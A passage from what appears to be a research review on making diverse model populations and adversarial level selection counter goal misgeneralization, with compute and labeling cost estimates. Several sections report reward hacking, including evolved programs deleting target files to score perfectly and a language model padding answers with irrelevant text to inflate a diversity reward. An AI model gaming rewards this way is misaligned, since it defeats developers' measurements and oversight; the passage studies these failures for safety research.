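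This is encouraging for premise 3, but Nilsen used the hidden score to identify the safe agents, whereas a user would have to find them without that score in an archive of up to 10,000 cells. The experiment also concerns reward hacking, since the honest agents earned less than the ones that cheated, whereas in CoinRun both goals earn full reward. None of the experiments by Nilsen, Windsor and colleagues, Eerlings and colleagues or Bolouri and colleagues tests whether MAP-Elites or novelty search can recover the intended goal when both goals earn full reward.

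### When an archive exposes an exploit and when it preserves one

Evolutionary search is very good at exploiting flawed measures. *Reward hacking and Goodhart's law by evolutionary algorithms* retells a case in which programs were evolved to match target outputs stored in text files. Many clearly broken programs suddenly had perfect scores because one of them had deleted the target files.

Nilsen describes an attempt to evolve jumping robots by rewarding the greatest height a robot's centre of gravity reached. This produced very tall robots. The researcher then rewarded the height reached by the block that had started lowest. The robots were still tall, but now they fell on their heads, swinging their feet high into the air.

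Searching for variety may even make such discoveries more likely. Nilsen argues that evolutionary algorithms are more prone than reinforcement learning agents to find exploits because they try so many different solutions. Other learning systems find exploits too. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from across machine learning, as a sequel to a 2020 collection about evolutionary algorithms. They argue that such behaviour is a general characteristic of complex learning systems.

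An archive can help people notice an exploit if the exploit stands out in it. For instance, a solution in a cell that ought to be empty is a good reason to look more closely. In one harmless case, the researchers thought the six-legged robot described earlier could not walk without any foot touching the ground, but MAP-Elites filled the cell for such gaits by making it walk on its elbows.

A pattern across cells can be just as revealing. If the descriptors for the jumping robots had included body height, the archive would have shown scores rising steadily with height and kept the best short robots for comparison. An ordinary search that returned only one tall robot would have given its designer less evidence of the link between height and score.

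But if an exploit and an honest solution have the same descriptors, the archive keeps only the one that scores higher. If that is the exploit, the evidence that an honest solution was possible is lost. The exploit can then spread, because a modified copy may behave differently enough to enter another cell and displace an honest solution there. The flaw in the deleted-files case affected the scores of many programs at once, so broken programs could have filled every cell of an archive. The result would then have looked excellent, with high coverage and a high QD-score.

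Checking the stored solutions with a separate measure would help, as long as that measure did not have the same flaw. The archive can supply varied solutions to check, but the measure used to build it cannot show which ones exploit the flaw.

### Rewarding a language model for variety

A diversity score can itself become a target for exploitation. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, trained language models to give several good but different responses to each prompt. They convert each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculate the similarity s of every pair. For two responses, the diversity term is

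ln(4 − s²).

The diversity term is 1.10 for two identical responses (s = 1) and 1.39 for two unrelated ones (s = 0). For more than two responses, it uses the determinant of a table of their similarities, which also detects when the responses form a few tight clusters. Training maximises the total reward plus a multiple of the diversity term.

On reasoning problems, they first used a reward that depended only on whether the answer was correct. The model learned to give the correct answer and then add random or irrelevant text, which did not lower the reward. Two responses could therefore contain the same solution and still count as different because the added text was about different subjects.

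Chen and colleagues solved this by using a reward model that scores the whole response. On grade-school mathematics problems, the final model was correct 76.3 per cent of the time with one attempt, about the same as the 76.8 per cent for a model trained without the diversity term. With ten attempts, at least one answer was correct 91.2 per cent of the time, against 87.9 per cent without the term. So the diversity term produced useful variety once padding could lower the score. But Chen and colleagues list the need for a reward model as a limitation, and a reward model can also learn shortcuts.

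Training produced a difference that was easy to learn but unrelated to the choice that mattered, as it had with the classifier that reversed its answer whenever a photograph showed a fence.

### Varying the levels instead of the agents

Designers who suspect that their agents have learned the wrong goal can also change the training levels. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in only 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun. Someone has to think of moving the coin, however, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that search for such levels automatically.

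An agent's regret in a level is the highest return any agent could earn there minus the return this agent earns. Suppose a mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese, which is in the corner of the maze in 99 per cent of levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner earns 0.99 on average. If training stops once the average is within 0.02 of the maximum, the mouse may well never learn to do anything else. But its regret is 1 in any level where the cheese is elsewhere. Minimax-regret training uses an adversary to pick the levels with the highest regret, so the adversary would keep picking these levels until the mouse learned to go to the cheese.

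Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works with an ideal adversary. An agent that recognised every level and acted perfectly would have no regret anywhere. If training gets within ε of that standard, the agent's expected regret is at most ε for any mixture of levels, including the one it meets after training, so its average return there is within ε of the best possible.

A low return would be a worse guide than high regret. In a maze where a wall encloses the cheese, every agent earns nothing, so an adversary looking for low returns might pick that maze repeatedly. Regret in that maze is zero because no agent could have done better.

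The researchers varied the share of levels in which the wrong goal fails, from 0.001 to 10 per cent. With ordinary training, which samples levels at random, agents learned the wrong goal in two of three environments until the share reached about 10 per cent. In the third, 1 per cent was enough to prevent this. Regret-based methods generally needed a smaller share. With the strongest method, which could edit levels to make similar ones and had access to the highest possible return in each, agents learned the intended goal at every share tested above zero.

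In most tasks, it is unrealistic to know the highest possible return. A more practical version instead used the highest return any agent had earned so far in the level. In a task that involved collecting keys and opening chests, this version did worse than ordinary training. Agents seldom earned a high return by chance in the levels that mattered, so the estimate of the highest possible return there was too low and the estimated regret was small.

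The adversary also has to be able to reach levels that expose the mistake. If the cheese never leaves the corner in training, a method that only replays existing levels cannot find such a level. A method that edited levels succeeded even in this case, as long as its edits could move the cheese.

For a problem like CoinRun, this approach has stronger evidence behind it than evolving a varied set of agents. It trains one agent, so developers don't have to choose among many, and it has worked in several environments. But it needs a correct reward in the rare levels, which Armstrong and colleagues did not use. Their approach suits cases where developers can observe new conditions but cannot score what happens in them.

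Using more varied levels or a better adversary does not correct a wrong reward. If a household robot earns more reward for hiding clutter than for tidying it, a robot that tidies has higher regret than one that hides. Minimax-regret training would then select the rooms where tidying loses the most reward and train the robot to hide things there.

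## What a diverse population costs

Premise 5 is that developers can afford to train and examine a varied population. Most of the networks and agents described so far were small, so experimenters could train dozens or even thousands. With larger models, the cost depends mainly on how much of the network the members share and how many settings developers have to try.

### Training the members

Training five networks takes five times as much compute as training one. The networks in a plain ensemble can train in parallel on five machines and finish in the time of a single run. D-BAT has to train its networks one at a time, because each learns to disagree with the ones already trained.

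DivDis needs only one network and one training run, however many heads it has. Lee and colleagues estimate that each step takes about twice the time and memory of a standard step. The increase comes from processing a batch of target photographs as well as a batch of source photographs, rather than from the heads. Each D-BAT network after the first also processes two batches per step, so if a standard run takes a day, five networks would take about 1 + 4 × 2 = 9 days.

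Comparing members with each other slows training, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the population size. When Rubinstein and colleagues trained five members on ImageNet, one pass through the training images took 585 seconds if every batch compared all the members, and 53 seconds if it compared one random pair. The ensemble trained with one random pair per batch was also more accurate on artworks, scoring 48.1 per cent against 44.9 per cent with all pairs, although comparing all pairs was slightly better for detecting mildly corrupted images.

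The paper describes the computation needed for training as constant regardless of the number of members, but its timings do not support this. With 50 members and one random pair per batch, a pass took 2,189 seconds, 41 times as long as with five members. One likely reason is that the method weights each example by the whole ensemble's error, so every member must still process every image. Even so, ten passes at this speed take about six hours on graphics cards with only 12 GB of memory.

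### What a shared network saves and gives up

Those times were possible only because the members shared a frozen pretrained network and trained just their last two layers. Sharing can also save memory. For the collages of four small pictures, each separate model had 3,394 parameters, with 3,360 in the part that DivDis shares and 34 in the head. One network with five heads would need 3,530 parameters, compared with 16,970 for five separate models.

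Sharing most of the network among the models is more efficient, but it can remove the diversity that the population was meant to provide. When Lee and colleagues gave the gradient method 16 separate models, it partly learned all four cues. When the 16 models shared everything except their heads, it scored 99.7 per cent on the handwritten digit and between 50 and 51 per cent on the other three cues, where guessing scores 50. Using 32 heads made no difference. DivDis did better with a shared network, probably because it compares answers instead of gradients.

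The heads can use only what the frozen layers already encode. Rubinstein and colleagues also tried their method on a frozen ResNet-18, a smaller and older network, training only the last layer. The diversified ensemble and a plain one both scored 20.8 per cent on artworks. The ResNet-18's weaker features are a more likely explanation than the single trained layer, because training one layer instead of two had made little difference with the stronger network.

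Gillis and Trappenberg describe the same trade-off in methods for estimating uncertainty. Computing requirements generally rise from a single network to a shared network with several heads and then to separate networks, and only methods that use full networks with separate parameters reach clearly different solutions. However, some single-network methods are among the best at detecting unfamiliar inputs, which they do by measuring how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. A developer who only wants a warning about unfamiliar inputs may not need a population, though the warning would not give them a model that recognises animals.

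### Members without full training

Retraining is the simplest way to add members to a population, but the compute required grows quickly. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) used 1,500 medical-imaging models, 50 for each combination of dataset and architecture. The 50 models in each group started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the starting weights of the last layer, so even this large population lacked variety from pretraining.

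Some methods produce members with less computation. Snapshot ensembles save copies of one network at different points in a single training run. Dropout sampling switches off random parts of a finished network and requires no further training, but Eerlings and colleagues note that its diversity is limited and hard to control.

Adapters are small trainable additions to a frozen network. A layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights has 16.8 million weights. A common kind of adapter adds to this table the product of two thin tables, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096, which together have 65,536 weights. Five such adapters add about 2 per cent to the layer's storage. Adapters save much less computation than storage, because training still runs the whole network forwards and sends gradients back through it. Skipping the updates to the frozen weights removes about a third of the arithmetic.

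*Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports a parameter-efficient way to build a diverse population of models that first rate an image for named traits and then predict its class from the ratings. The method found more diverse models than competing methods did while keeping them accurate. For pictures of beavers, five of the models predicted the same class from different mixtures of physical, behavioural and contextual traits. Named traits make these differences easier for people to inspect, but a trait rating can itself rely on a shortcut.

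The modulation layers that Eerlings and colleagues use need no gradients or retraining, but the search still has to run each candidate on the training set to measure its accuracy and its disagreement with the original. A training step takes roughly three times as much compute as running the network, so 60 training passes take about as much as testing 180 candidates. The search also keeps a table of how its adjustable numbers vary together. This table has about half a million separate entries for 1,000 numbers, and the search takes a lot of compute beyond several hundred. It therefore explores only models close to one trained model, and a developer who needs a very different solution may still have to retrain.

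### Running the finished population

Five separate networks take five times as much compute to run as one if every member answers every question. Selecting one member reduces this to the compute of a single model, which favours selection when a system will answer millions of questions. Heads that share layers add little compute whether one or all of them are used, because the shared layers run only once per input.

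Averaging the members' weights into one network avoids running every member, but it is less accurate than averaging their answers. In tests by Rubinstein and colleagues, a network averaged from five members scored 46.1 per cent on artworks, and one averaged from 50 scored 46.5 per cent. These scores were 2.6 and 7.3 points lower than those from averaging the members' answers, so most of the benefit of a large population required running all of it.

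### Filling an archive

In quality-diversity search, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of descriptors. With ten intervals per descriptor, d descriptors give 10ᵈ cells. The table shows the least work needed to put one agent in every cell, if no attempt is wasted. The last column uses the number of trials Colas and colleagues ran for each new agent when they estimated gradients from noisy copies. They ran 10,000 trials for the copies and 30 to measure the result.

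| Descriptors | Cells | Trials at one per agent | Trials at 10,030 per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 1 million |
| 4 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 1 million | 10 billion |

Colas and colleagues used four descriptors and filled only a small part of the grid. In their maze, where a trial lasted 3,000 time steps, producing a single new agent took 30 million simulation steps. With a similar number of trials per generation, random mutation took more than three days, about three times as long as the gradient versions, even though it seems to need far less computation per agent.

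Pierrot and colleagues explain that PGA-MAP-Elites stores what happened in every trial and trains its reward-estimating network on those records, so it can use gradients to improve an agent without running thousands of extra trials. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022) compared versions that each created 100 new agents per generation. The version that used only mutation had a QD-score about a tenth as high as the versions that also used gradients.

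One method in *Differentiable Quality Diversity* (2021) uses a third of its evaluation budget to compute gradients. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the task. When each trial is a long simulation, the trials take up most of the running time, but in other problems computing the gradients can take longer than the trials.

A surrogate model can also reduce the number of trials. It predicts candidates' performance and descriptors with little compute, so the search tests only the promising ones.

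Storage is a minor problem for small agents but a serious one for large models. An archive of 10,000 networks with 100,000 weights each takes about 4 GB at four bytes per weight. The same number of 7-billion-parameter language models would take about 140 TB at two bytes per weight. *MAP-Elites with Descriptor-Conditioned Gradients and Archive Distillation into a Single Policy* (2023) reduces storage by compressing the archive into one network. Someone may also have to review the results, which would take 167 hours for 10,000 agents at one minute each.

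### Data, tuning and lost accuracy

Disagreement training usually needs target data, and sometimes a lot of it. On Camelyon17, DivDis had 600,030 unlabelled images from the official target collection, more than the 455,954 labelled source images. Photographs of animals may be nearly free to collect, but a new hospital's scans can require permission and secure storage. Choosing a member requires few additional labels, typically 16 in the DivDis experiments.

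The search for good settings can take more compute than training the final population. Lee and colleagues tried 16 combinations of penalty weights on Waterbirds. Each run takes twice the compute of standard training, so the search was equivalent to 32 standard runs. On MultiNLI they set the weight of the mutual-information penalty to 1,000 instead of their more usual 10, so a developer cannot assume that one setting will work everywhere. Pagliardini and colleagues tried six or seven penalty weights on each of their natural datasets. The search and training for Waterbirds, Camelyon17 and Office-Home took about two weeks on a V100, a data-centre graphics processor.

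Training models to disagree usually lowers ordinary accuracy only slightly when the pressure to disagree is moderate. In one test on familiar kinds of image, four D-BAT networks averaged 91.2 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for a plain ensemble. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, a single standard model scored 85.4 per cent, five diversified members 85.3 per cent and 50 members 83.7 per cent. When Rubinstein and colleagues tuned five members to detect unfamiliar kinds of object, accuracy fell to 82.9 per cent.

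Choosing the intended cue can reduce accuracy by more than this, even if training goes perfectly. In the collages, the best classifier based on the small colour photograph is 31 points less accurate than the best one based on the handwritten digit. If the photograph is the intended cue, a developer who selects the member that uses it accepts that loss on familiar data in exchange for a model that works when the digit is misleading.

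### A budget for five members

Suppose a standard training run costs $100 and a labelled target photograph costs $0.50. These prices are invented, but the method works with other prices. The mix rate is 10 per cent, so one target photograph in ten shows a cow on sand or a camel on grass.

The first of five separate D-BAT networks costs $100 to train and the other four cost $200 each, for a total of $900. This assumes the developer stores the earlier networks' answers on the target photographs instead of recomputing them. Trying six penalty weights means training the last four networks six times, which raises the total to $100 + 6 × $800 = $4,900. Training five DivDis heads on one network costs $200, or $3,200 with a search over 16 settings. Buying 16 labels adds $8 for either population.

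The alternative is to train one standard model for $100 and spend the rest of the budget on labeling random target photographs. About a tenth of those photographs will break the usual pairing, and nobody has to know what the shortcut is in advance.

| | Five separate networks | Five shared heads |
|---|---|---|
| Population and labels, settings already known | $908 | $208 |
| Population and labels, with the search | $4,908 | $3,208 |
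| Exceptions the same money buys, settings already known | About 160 | About 20 |
| Exceptions the same money buys, with the search | About 960 | About 620 |

On Waterbirds, Lee and colleagues found that DivDis with four target labels beat a standard model given 128 exceptions. This suggests that $208 is better spent on shared heads than on 20 exceptions if good settings are already known. A full search costs as much as 620 exceptions or more, far beyond the range they tested. Retraining one layer on validation data rich in exceptions worked well on ordinary Waterbirds, so labels may well be the better purchase at that scale.

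Whether a population or more labels is the better use of money depends on prices. If a specialist charges $20 per label, the full budgets pay for finding only about 26 and 17 exceptions, which favours the population. If a training run costs $1 million and labels still cost $0.50, even the cheapest population costs as much as finding 200,000 exceptions. Labels also show how often the chosen model is wrong, which a population's disagreements do not. But paying for labels helps little when nobody can tell which answer is right, as with measurement tampering.

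### Large language models

The experiments with BERT and reward models showed that separate pretraining produces the most useful variety in large language models, but pretraining is also the most expensive stage. Suppose a model learns from 10 trillion words or word fragments in pretraining and 100 million in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning it five times instead of once adds less than 0.005 per cent to the training data the developer has to process, whereas pretraining five models multiplies the total by five.

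The published comparisons used models much smaller than today's leading ones and varied only the seed. They do not show how much the models from five very large pretraining runs would differ, or whether disagreement training during pretraining would produce a model that avoids a shared shortcut.

Using models that other companies have already trained avoids the cost of pretraining. *DEI* (2026) tests this in quality-diversity search, with language models proposing the solutions. A mixed group of models achieved a higher QD-score and coverage than an equally expensive group of copies of one model, and its solutions also worked better on held-out tests. Mixing existing models is a cheap way to add variety to a search, but models from different developers still make many of the same errors, and customers cannot retrain them from scratch to remove a shared shortcut.
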